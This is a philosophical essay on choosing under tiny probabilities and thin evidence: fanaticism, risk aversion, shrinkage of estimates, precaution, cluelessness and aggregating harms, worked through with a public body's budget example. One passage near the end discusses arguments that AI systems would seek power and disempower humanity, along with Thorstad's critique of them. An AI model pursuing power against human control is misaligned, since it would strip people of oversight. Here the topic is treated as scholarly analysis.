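| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Long shot plus planet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each of the last two rows gives a 20% chance of one life, and the same chance of two, three and four. They differ only in the remaining 20%, where the long shot gives 1,000 lives and the safe option gives five. So the long shot must be better once we include the planet. If the planet is irrelevant to our choice, the long shot must also be better without it. With a million columns instead of five, the same reasoning favours a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more than a million lives over one life for certain.

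To resist this argument, we must either let the distant planet affect our choice or reject stochastic dominance. Under that principle, we should prefer an option that is at least as likely as its rival to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Stochastic dominance is one of the least controversial principles in decision theory, and people who accept it may have to follow expected value quite often even if they reject expected value as a rule. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a proof that an option with higher expected utility will stochastically dominate its rival if we are uncertain enough about things our choice cannot affect. This uncertainty has the same role as the distant planet in the table. Dominance arises less readily when the higher expected utility comes from a tiny chance of a huge payoff.

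However, Barrett reports a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell that the two principles used to argue for fanaticism contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. Fanatics therefore cannot hold both without restriction either. They could say that unaffected events are irrelevant only if they are statistically independent of the choice. Kosonen thinks this narrower principle removes the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. But fanatics would need a reason to accept it after giving up the general one.

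Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. Suppose a coin will be flipped until it lands heads, saving two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. This is a version of the St Petersburg game. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total, and there are infinitely many possible results, so the expected total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected lives saved must value the game above every result it could have.

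Kosonen shows how to exploit such a person. He is first given a slightly better game that saves one extra life whatever happens. When he learns the result, he will pay $100 to swap it for a new ordinary game, however good the result was. Because he can foresee this, he will pay $50 beforehand to make sure that nobody offers him the swap, even though he could have kept the result for nothing. Fanatics can reply that we learn little about real choices from games with infinitely many outcomes. But Barrett adds that a fanatic who thinks infinite value is even remotely possible would have to devote all his effort to pursuing it.

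### Limiting how much an outcome can count

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to put a limit on utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in a decision. Suppose a disaster that kills n people counts as:

100 million × n / (n + 100 million)

A few deaths then count almost in full, but even the largest disaster counts as fewer than 100 million deaths. The death of 800 million people counts as about 89 million, so Programme B prevents the equivalent of about nine deaths instead of 80. Programme A now ranks first because it prevents 20 deaths for certain, even if we ignore the 100,000 lesser harms it also prevents.

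The problem with a limit is that each death counts for less when many others are dying. After 800 million deaths, each further death counts about 1/81 as much as in an ordinary year, so saving 80 people during the catastrophe would rank below saving one person in an ordinary year. We could avoid this by setting the limit at many trillions of deaths, but then Programme B would be worth almost exactly 80 again, and so would many programmes with a much smaller chance of success.

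A limit on the value of good outcomes has similar problems. Barrett imagines someone who is almost certain that ten billion people exist, but thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁸ that he is alone. If ten billion lives are close enough to the limit, he should prefer adding one life in the unlikely case to adding 10⁶⁰ lives in the likely one. This is worse than fanaticism, since he gives up an enormous, nearly certain gain for a tiny chance of adding one life.

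An upper limit on utility doesn't reliably favour everyday help. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that if humanity will probably have a very good future, the world is likely to end up near that limit. Saving one more life would then add almost nothing, while extinction would still be a huge loss. A tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could therefore rank above saving a life for certain.

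### Ignoring small chances

Another approach is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Barrett lists three proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in 1777, the mathematician Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 in 1785, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in two quadrillion. The philosopher Nicholas Smith also defends ignoring outcomes that are unlikely enough.

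If we apply the threshold to each outcome separately, the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 1% risk of catastrophe over a year is the same as 365 daily risks of about one in 36,500. Each daily risk is below Buffon's threshold, so we would ignore the whole risk if we listed it day by day. Tail discounting avoids this problem. We rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore outcomes at each end up to the threshold probability, and calculate the expected value of the rest.

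Applying Buffon's threshold in this way barely affects Programme B. Ignoring the worst one in 10,000 of the possibilities leaves most of the 1% chance of catastrophe. The programme still lowers that chance by one in ten million, so it prevents about 80 deaths in expectation. Condorcet's and Monton's lower thresholds don't remove these deaths from the calculation either.

The result for extinction is less stable. We supposed earlier that the catastrophe had one chance in a thousand of ending the species, which makes the chance of extinction from this source one in 100,000. If nothing else could cause extinction, we would ignore it under Buffon's threshold. But if other dangers raised the total risk to one in a thousand, extinction would no longer fall entirely within the ignored tail, and Programme B's effect on it would count. Unrelated dangers would therefore make Programme B more valuable,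 even though it did exactly the same thing.

Barrett has a similar complaint about tail discounting. In his example, a donor can save 1,000 lives or fund research that has one chance in 10¹⁸ of producing an enormous number of happy lives. If there is already a 1% chance of a future that good, tail discounting favours the research, even though this existing chance makes the donor's money no more likely to make a difference.

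He is therefore more attracted to difference-making discounting, which applies the threshold to the difference an action makes. Programme B has a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so its 80 deaths don't count under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold. They count in full under Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, which is 200 million times smaller than Programme B's chance of success. The case against Programme B therefore depends on both where we set the threshold and what we apply it to.

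Barrett does not think the threshold has to be exact. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but three grains are not a heap. In the same way, no single trade with the devil seems to turn a chance worth taking into a negligible one, yet a one-in-10²¹ chance is negligible. This is a good reply to the continuum argument, and more believable than drawing a line at exactly one in 144,768. But it may leave us without a verdict on Programme B, whose effect lies between the proposed thresholds.

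Difference-making discounting also conflicts with stochastic dominance. It implies that the distant planet in the earlier table is irrelevant to our choice, so if the long shot's chance were small enough to ignore, the safe option would rank first even with the planet included. Barrett finds this tolerable because fanatics also have to restrict one of the two principles.

### Small contributions, separately and together

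A threshold on differences is hardest to defend when many people can contribute. If each of the 100,000 towns that could fund a programme like B treats one chance in ten million as zero, it should prefer to save one person for certain. Together the towns would save 100,000 people but leave the whole 1% risk in place, an expected loss of eight million lives. A national government with the same money would be deciding whether to remove a 1% risk. That is above all three thresholds, so the government could fund every programme. It is hard to believe that the right use of the money depends on whether one government or 100,000 towns spend it.

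Tarsney has a more general argument against ignoring small differences in probability. He notes that voters and people who work to prevent extinction usually make a small change to a probability that is already substantial, as the public body does with Programme B. They almost never face a choice between certain failure and a tiny chance of success. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism in real decisions therefore has to limit the weight of small changes as well as small probabilities. Tarsney shows that anyone who does this consistently ends up with circular preferences.

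Suppose a man would always accept an extra day of healthy life in return for a one-in-a-thousand increase in the risk of any loss, however large. He receives 1,000 such offers before somebody draws one of 1,000 balls. Each time he accepts, he gains a day whichever ball is drawn, but somebody marks one more ball, and he will lose 1,001 days if the ball drawn is marked. He accepts every offer, so all the balls are marked. He gains 1,000 days and loses 1,001, which leaves him a day worse off than if he had refused every offer.

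Tarsney's proof assumes only that every outcome could be better or worse, that we should prefer a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain, and that preferences should not run in a circle. The same argument applies to a threshold of one in ten million, though it takes ten million offers. He thinks needing so many offers makes the circle less damaging in practice, but that it is still a serious problem.

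The proof doesn't establish fanaticism, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does. He suggests that people may have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a small change in risk, provided that their earlier choices constrain their later ones. The man could then accept 999 offers and refuse the last, which would save him from a certain loss but still leave him with a 99.9% chance of ending up two days worse off. Tarsney concedes that such behaviour might be unreasonable even if it is not irrational. A public body that regularly lets small risks pass would do better to track the total from the start.

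Kosonen considers a different remedy, collective difference-making, under which people ask what they could change as a group. The towns pass this test because together they can remove a 1% risk. The victims of Pascal's mugger presumably fail it, since the stranger's story would still almost certainly be false no matter how many of them paid.

It is less clear who belongs to the group. If the other towns have refused to take part, the remaining town cannot count their contributions towards removing the 1% risk. But its own programme still lowers the risk by one in ten million, as it would if everyone took part. So even a town acting alone has some reason to count its effect, as long as the effects add up and none depends on the others. This is a reason to value Programme B at its full 80 deaths, though that still ranks it below Programme A, at 120.

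### Aversion to risk

So far, the alternatives to expected value have either limited how much an outcome can count or removed small chances altogether. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), instead allows people to give more weight to worse outcomes. To use her formula, we list the possible outcomes from worst to best and give them utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on:

risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

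Here p₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, p₃ is the probability of getting u₃ or better, and r converts each probability into a weight. We start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by r. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of doing better than the worst outcome counts as only 25%.

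Programme B raises the chance of the better outcome, in which the catastrophe does not happen, from 0.99 to 0.9900001. Squaring both numbers gives weights that differ by about 1.98 in ten million, and multiplying the difference by 800 million lives gives about 158. Programme A adds the equivalent of 120 lives whether or not the catastrophe happens, so it is still worth 120. Programme B therefore ranks first under aversion to bad outcomes.

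If we apply the same formula to the difference each programme makes, the ranking reverses. At worst, funding Programme B changes nothing, and it has a one in ten million chance of saving 800 million people. Squaring that probability gives one in 100 trillion, so Programme B counts as saving 0.000008 lives, while Programme A still counts as saving 120.

Two equally cautious people could therefore disagree about the programmes, because one fears the catastrophe and the other fears wasting the money. Tarsney argues that we ultimately ought to care about how things turn out, not about the difference we make. He seems right, at least about a public body. People at risk from a catastrophe have good reason to care whether it happens, but very little reason to care whether this particular programme prevented it.

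However, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024) that someone who gives extra weight to the worst possibilities may prefer that humanity end soon. If humanity survives, its future might be long and happy, but it might also be long and full of suffering, which could be far worse than extinction.

Suppose a happy future is worth 100, a miserable one is worth −100 and extinction is worth 0. If survival has a 70% chance of leading to the happy future, its expected value is 40, so someone who maximises expected value prefers it to extinction. With the risk-weighting function r(p) = p², the value of survival is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, and extinction ranks slightly higher. If the chance of a happy future is 80%, the risk-weighted value of survival rises to 28 and survival ranks higher again. Pettigrew's conclusion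 therefore depends on how likely a terrible future is, how bad it would be and how averse to risk we are.

His argument is a problem for people who value preventing extinction mainly for the sake of future generations. It has little effect on how we count the 80 deaths that Programme B prevents among people alive at the time, since the catastrophe would almost certainly not end the species. But the 10,000 future lives we added earlier would count in the programme's favour only if a future containing them was worth the risk.

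## Probabilities that rest on thin evidence

We assumed at the start that the public body knows how much Programme B lowers the chance of a catastrophe. In practice somebody has to estimate it, and the estimate may be little better than a guess.

A harm can be improbable without being speculative, or the reverse, though people sometimes say "speculative" when they mean "improbable." Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, so we have strong evidence that a collision this century is unlikely. If a new food additive closely resembles a chemical that damages the kidneys, and nobody has tested it, the evidence is weak, but the additive may well be harmful. Calling a harm speculative therefore gives no reason to think that it won't happen.

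### Risk and uncertainty

The usual names for this distinction come from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where we know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. A fire insurer, for example, knows roughly how many in every 10,000 houses will burn down this year, though not which ones. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we cannot form such a group, generally because the situation is too unusual. We have no group of similar cases for the catastrophe in our example, so its 1% probability is an opinion.

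Knight thought this made no practical difference to someone facing a single decision, who will form an opinion about the odds and act on it as if it were a known probability. Many philosophers disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with a coin that nobody has tossed and that may be biased. It seems reasonable to give heads a probability of a half for both coins. The evidence is equally balanced between heads and tails, but there is much more of it for the first coin, and philosophers call this amount the weight of the evidence.

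People who prefer single probabilities can reply that weight shows up in how easily a probability changes. If we start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one head raises the probability of heads on the untested coin from 50% to 67%. After a hundred evenly split tosses, another head would raise the probability only to 50.5%. This is a useful measure of how much we have left to learn, but it gives us no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin. The *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) reports the complaint that standard Bayesian theory gives weight no role in choice.

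### Using a range of probabilities

An experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people consider how much evidence a probability rests on. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue can justify both choices, since the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely.

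The choices make sense if we give blue a range of probabilities, from zero to two-thirds, and judge each bet by its lowest probability of winning. Red has a one-third chance of winning, while blue might have none. "Blue or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" might have only a one-third chance. Not everyone chooses this way, and those who do may instead suspect that whoever offers the bet filled the urn to cheat them.

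The public body could treat Programme B in the same way. If its advisers can say only that the programme lowers the risk by between 0.5 and 3 in ten million, it prevents between 40 and 240 deaths in expectation. Programme A prevents the equivalent of 120, which lies inside that range. A body that judges each option by its lowest expected value will choose A. A body that ranks one option above another only when every probability in the range favours it will be unable to rank the two.

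Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the body were indifferent, one extra life saved by Programme A would be enough to make it prefer A. With a range this wide, A could save ten more people and B would still be better under some of the probabilities. This seems to accurately reflect how little the body knows, but it still has to decide how to spend the money.

The philosopher Adam Elga has objected that ranges can also lead to bad choices. Suppose somebody offers you two bets in turn on the untested coin. The first wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails, and the second wins £15 on tails and loses £10 on heads. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. But if you give heads a range from zero to one and judge each bet by its lowest expected value, each appears to lose £10, so you refuse both. Judging the bets together avoids this, but then whether you should take the second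 depends on whether you took the first, which is odd if you care only about money. It is less odd for a public body, which ought to consider its budget as a whole.

### Shrinking rough estimates

Another approach keeps single-number estimates but gives rough ones less weight. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second more. A beer-ranking website handles this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, worth 3.66 stars each, to every beer's score. By that formula, the first restaurant would get 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

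Karnofsky worried about donors who multiply several guesses together and then fund whichever option gets the highest result. If all donors did this, he argued, charities would gain by claiming enormous benefits and publishing few details. He also thought donors would have no reason to pay for a sceptical investigation of their favourite programme.

Rough estimates mislead even when they are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose ten programmes would each prevent exactly ten deaths, and our estimates have a standard error of 30, so about two-thirds of them fall within 30 of the truth. The highest estimate will be about 56 on average, and it will belong to the programme we overestimated most. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that if we choose the option with the highest estimate, it will usually turn out worse than we estimated, even if our estimates are unbiased.

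The remedy is to combine the estimate with a prior, which is what we would have expected before seeing it. If both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the formula is:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean. A less precise estimate has a larger error variance and therefore a smaller weight, w.

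Suppose the body estimates that Programme B prevents 80 deaths, with a standard error of 30. From experience, it expects a programme at this price to prevent 10 deaths on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The estimate's weight is then 100 / (100 + 900), or 0.1, and the adjusted figure is 10 + 0.1 × 70, or 17 deaths. Programme A is certain to prevent 20 deaths, so its figure needs no adjustment. Programme A therefore ranks first even if we count only deaths.

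Toby Ord replied in the comments that he accepted this kind of adjustment as a way of calculating expected value correctly, not as an alternative to it. He seems right about the theory. Karnofsky's disagreement was more practical. He doubted that anyone could write down a good prior for charity and preferred to rely partly on intuition, though he admitted that intuition can become an excuse for believing what one wants.

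### How much depends on the prior

The figure of 17 comes mostly from the prior, and a small change to it reverses the ranking by deaths alone.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight on the estimate | Deaths Programme B prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 32 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 66 |

Programme B overtakes A's 20 deaths once the standard deviation is a little over 12, or if we keep it at 10 and raise the prior mean from 10 to 15. But no standard deviation will take B above 80, so it still ranks below A when we count the lesser harms.

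David Barry, another commenter on GiveWell's post, showed how much this could matter for real charities. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of charities in its field. The prior is about $4,500 per life if the cost of saving a life varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, and about $260 if it varies by a factor of ten. Barry suspected that this difference explained much of the dispute between GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

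How much a surprising estimate shrinks also depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior, results far from the mean are almost impossible, so the formula shrinks a surprising estimate by the same proportion as an ordinary one. Under a heavy-tailed prior, extreme results are rare but possible, so a surprising estimate shrinks less. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) illustrates the difference with the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who got a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts in 1970, when the average for the 18 players in the sample was 26.5%. For the rest of the season, the normal prior predicted 29.0% and the heavy-tailed prior predicted 31.4%, while his actual figure was 34.6%.

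Experiments on websites show the same pattern. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, report that most changes to Microsoft's search engine do very little and that a few outliers account for a large share of the gains. It is therefore best to shrink small estimates heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

We can build a heavy-tailed prior for Programme B by mixing a narrow bell curve with a wide one, as *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) does for online experiments. Suppose B has a 90% chance of being the ordinary kind of programme described above and a 10% chance of belonging to a group with the same mean but a standard deviation of 100, which includes a few superb programmes and a few terrible ones. A programme in the second group is nearly three times as likely as an ordinary one to produce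 an estimate of 80, so that estimate raises the chance that B belongs there to 24%. The adjusted estimate is then about 31 deaths instead of 17. Even an initial chance of 2% would be enough to raise the adjusted estimate above 20.

The difference is much greater for very large claims. When we counted future generations, Programme B was worth 10,080 lives. If that estimate has a standard error of 5,000, the normal prior reduces it to 10.04, which is less than the 17 we got from an estimate of 80. Karnofsky welcomes this result. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). Once X is above 1, this value falls as X grows, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by promising more.

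But a normal prior with a standard deviation of ten makes 10,000 lives practically impossible, so using it assumes most of what the argument was supposed to show. Ord's main technical objection was that the right prior in such cases is neither normal nor log-normal (normal on a scale where each step multiplies the value). Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, also finds that allowing for error is not enough to escape the mugger. In his model, the size of the prize is certain, and the only error is in judging how likely the mugger is to deliver it. Allowing for that error reduces the value of the offer by some finite factor, so a large enough prize can still offset the reduction.

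Russell adds that we should sometimes adjust rough estimates upwards. Suppose half of all muggers have a one in 10¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a one in 10²⁰ chance, and you cannot tell them apart. You should then give every mugger the average, which is about half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one. A mugger who seems unusually dishonest therefore deserves a higher probability of being honest than your first impression suggests. Caution about rough estimates thus means moving them towards the prior, which could make a neglected danger look larger.

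Heavy tails don't make every large estimate credible either. The analysts at Microsoft know their standard errors because they test each change on millions of users. The body has no comparable way to measure the error in an estimate of 10,080 lives, and a mistake in the model may be a more likely explanation for such a figure than an exceptionally effective programme.

### Acting on the worst case

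Shrinkage usually lowers the ranking of a danger that has little evidence behind it. The precautionary principle, which is a family of rules, tends to do the opposite. Under a common version, uncertainty does not justify inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that some philosophers treat the principle as a rule of rational choice for situations where we cannot assign probabilities.

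The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a careful version in 2006. It recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under these conditions:

- We have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- We care relatively little about what we could gain above the worst outcome that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that we could not accept.
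- The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

The last condition stops the principle from applying to every imaginable disaster. Hopster notes that other philosophers have similar requirements, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". The condition does require some judgement of likelihood, but judging that an outcome is realistic is easier than giving it a probability.

Suppose a factory wants to use a solvent that might poison a city's only water supply, and nobody can say how likely that is. A safe alternative costs slightly more. All four conditions hold, so the factory should use the alternative, even though nobody can calculate the expected harm.

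The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks too. Banning a pesticide may prevent birth defects but allow malaria to return. If the principle rules out any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both using the pesticide and banning it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give advice only because people notice some of the dangers and overlook others.

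This is a strong objection to a rule that considers only one danger, but Gardiner can reply that his version compares the worst outcomes of every option. If a return of malaria would be as bad as the birth defects, banning the pesticide doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome, and the principle doesn't recommend it. If another pesticide would control malaria equally well, the principle does recommend the ban. Read this way, the principle applies much less often than its supporters might hope. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

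Maximin favours Programme A. The catastrophe could happen whichever programme the body funds. If it happens after the body has chosen B, 800 million people die, along with the 20 whom A would have saved, and 100,000 others suffer lesser harms. A's worst outcome is therefore less bad, whatever the probability of catastrophe.

Precaution would favour prevention only if the body could remove the danger. The 100,000 towns could remove it together, but if each gave up a programme like A, they would lose two million lives for certain and leave ten billion lesser harms unprevented. The towns could hardly claim to care little about such large losses, so Gardiner's second condition would fail.

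The towns' choice illustrates a more general problem. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Anyone who divides a budget between the two has to make such trade-offs, so the principle is more useful for deciding whether to create a new danger than for deciding how much to spend on an existing one.

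### Cluelessness

So far, only the case for Programme B has rested on weak evidence. Programme A will certainly prevent deaths and lesser harms this year, but nobody knows its later effects.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit who spares a pregnant woman about 2,100 years ago in what is now southern Germany. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so changes who exists in later centuries. These effects may be far larger than the ones we can foresee. Lenman argues that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which actions are right.

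One answer is that the unknown effects cancel out. The woman's descendants might have included someone who prevented a war, and the bandit had no reason to think either possibility more likely. The expected value of the unforeseen effects was therefore zero, and he should have based his decision on the life in front of him.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts this answer for what she calls simple cluelessness, where we have no more reason to expect good surprises than bad ones. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions and cannot tell how to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may increase the population, or parents may have fewer children once they expect them to survive. A larger population may produce more inventions or more pollution. These effects have no obvious symmetry, so we cannot assume that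 they cancel out.

Suppose the later effects of Programme A could be worth anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000 lives in expectation. Adding the 120 lives from its immediate effects puts its total value between −880 and +1,120. Saving ten more people this year would hardly help us rank it against a programme with an equally wide range. So someone who refuses to fund Programme B because nobody can know its long-run effects has the same reason to refuse to fund A.

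Some longtermists think preventing extinction is an exception, because humanity's survival is a lasting effect with a fairly clear value. But that value is clear only if the future is likely to be good, and Pettigrew's argument above challenges that assumption. Lenman concludes instead that our reasons to help people cannot depend on the total consequences. A person who agrees can still rescue someone from drowning without considering the next 2,000 years. The body could likewise set aside the distant effects of both programmes and compare the deaths and injuries it can foresee. Programme A would then keep the advantage of better evidence, but only because we know more about its near effects.

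### Evidence that would change the ranking

Karnofsky worried that ranking by expected value leaves no reason to investigate, but a proper calculation can provide one. Suppose Programme B is equally likely to prevent no deaths or 160, which averages 80. If the body has to choose now, it will fund Programme A and prevent the equivalent of 120 deaths. If it could first learn which figure was correct, it would fund B half the time and A the other half, preventing the equivalent of 140 deaths on average. The study would therefore be worth funding if the same money spent elsewhere would prevent the equivalent of fewer than 20 deaths, and if the delay did little harm.

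A second estimate can raise a programme's rank if it is independent of the first. If a second team independently estimates that Programme B prevents 80 deaths, with the same standard error, the error variance of the combined estimate falls from 900 to 450. With the original normal prior, the adjusted figure then rises from 17 to about 23, which is above 20. If the second team copied the first team's assumptions, the figure should stay at 17. Similarly, a survey of a hundred experts may add much less than it seems to if they have all read the same three papers.

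It also matters whether the evidence is about the danger or about the remedy. A near miss may show that a catastrophe is more likely than previously thought without showing that Programme B would prevent it. If the risk doubles to 2% but the share of it that the programme can remove halves, the expected number of deaths prevented stays at 80.

Evidence about a danger is most useful when it would be much more likely if the danger were real. Suppose we give some route to catastrophe a 1% probability, then observe a warning sign that is ten times as likely if the route exists than if it doesn't. The probability rises to about 9%. If the sign is equally likely either way, the probability should stay at 1%, however alarming the sign looks.

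Disagreements about AI are mainly about claims of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on a popular podcast. Guests who disagreed about the risk of extinction differed over forecasts and causal claims, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, but seldom over current facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the finding suggests that testing those causal claims would help settle the ranking more than further describing today's systems.

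An argument can also weaken without any new observation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity, and he thinks the leading versions fail to show this. If he is right, anyone who relied on those versions should return to the probability they would have given without them. That probability need not be close to zero, since refuting an argument for a danger is different from finding evidence of safety.

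Evidence of safety usually comes from a search that would probably have found the danger. If a survey that would detect 90% of the large asteroids on course to hit the Earth finds none, the risk falls to about a tenth of what it was. A survey that would detect only 10% of them lowers the risk by only about a tenth. The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of safety. A decade without one has a 90% chance if the risk is 1% a year and a 99% chance if it is 0.1% a year, so it gives little reason to move a catastrophe down the ranking.

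## Many lesser harms against fewer grave ones

Programme A ranks above Programme B by expected harm only because we counted its 100,000 lesser harms as 100 deaths. The dispute over adding up harms to different people is easiest to see in cases without risk.

The best-known case is the Transmitter Room from Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other*, quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on a man called Jones at a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and a large audience is watching a World Cup match that will not finish for another hour.

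Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching. Suppose an hour of the shocks is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of the match. If we add up the viewers' losses, Jones has to wait once the audience exceeds a million. Many people find this conclusion appalling, but Bertram doubts that Scanlon can appeal to a widely shared conviction about the case.

### Three answers

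Under full aggregation, enough small harms can always outweigh a grave one. Utilitarians accept this, and so do most people who give extra weight to the worst off, because a finite extra weight only raises the number of small harms needed. Without aggregation, we compare people one at a time, so no number of small harms can outweigh a grave one. Under partial aggregation, the number of smaller harms matters only if each is serious enough compared with the larger one.

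In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people about two choices. The first was between saving a young adult's life and preventing some number of cases of paraplegia. The second was between saving a young adult's life and preventing some number of mild, day-long headaches.

| Answer | Could enough cases of paraplegia come before one life? | Could enough headaches? | Share of respondents |
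|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Yes | Yes | 4.1% |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No | 63.9% |
| No aggregation | No | No | 31.2% |
| None of these | No | Yes | 0.8% |

Most respondents were philosophy students at one university or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in aggregation were more likely to take part. The survey therefore shows only that partial aggregation appeals to people beyond the few philosophers who have defended it in print.

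### Taurek's refusal to add

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek rejects aggregation even when the harms are equal. He imagines owning a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If they were all strangers to him, he would flip a coin, and he would do the same for fifty people against one. He argues that if five people die, each loses a life, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

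Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves. If the one person, David, owned the drug, he could take it without wronging the five. Taurek infers that any other owner with no special duty to the five could give it to David. By the same reasoning, since a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, a third party may save that man's arm and let the stranger die.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) points out that this inference assumes our duty to help strangers cannot depend on how much we ourselves would lose. That is hard to believe, because a man who would lose his arm by saving a stranger has an excuse for letting the stranger die that a bystander with nothing to lose does not have.

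People who reject aggregation can depart from Taurek here and help whoever has the strongest claim, meaning the strongest moral ground for being helped. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls this view Anti-Aggregation. It requires us to rescue Jones, but also to save one life rather than prevent any number of cases of paraplegia. Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, doubts that anyone who thought about it seriously could believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

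### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Partial aggregation is an attempt to rescue Jones without ignoring large numbers of people who face paraplegia. Scanlon suggested that a smaller harm should count against a larger one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed a precise version of this idea, called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which has five rules:

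1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy all of them.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

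The fourth rule needs a way to decide which claims are strong enough. In his later paper, Voorhoeve asks us to imagine that we have the weaker claim and a stranger has the stronger one, and that we care about ourselves as much as morality permits and about the stranger as little as it permits. Our claim is relevant if we could then permissibly put it first, and irrelevant otherwise.

Suppose a man can pay for treatment that will save him from paraplegia or for treatment that will save a stranger's life. Voorhoeve thinks the man may choose his own treatment, so paraplegia is relevant when weighed against death. But the man may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are not relevant, no matter how many people have them. Like Taurek, Voorhoeve starts from what people may do for themselves, but he uses this only to decide whose claims count, not to infer that a third party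 may take the man's side.

Suppose the public body can prevent either 100,000 lesser harms or 50 certain deaths. The lesser harms again count as 100 deaths, so under full aggregation the body should prevent them. Under Voorhoeve's view, the body first asks whether a person may let a stranger die to avoid a harm about as bad as losing two weeks of life, such as a long bout of flu. If not, none of the 100,000 claims is relevant, and the body should prevent the deaths. It should do so even if there were 100 million lesser harms, or only one death.

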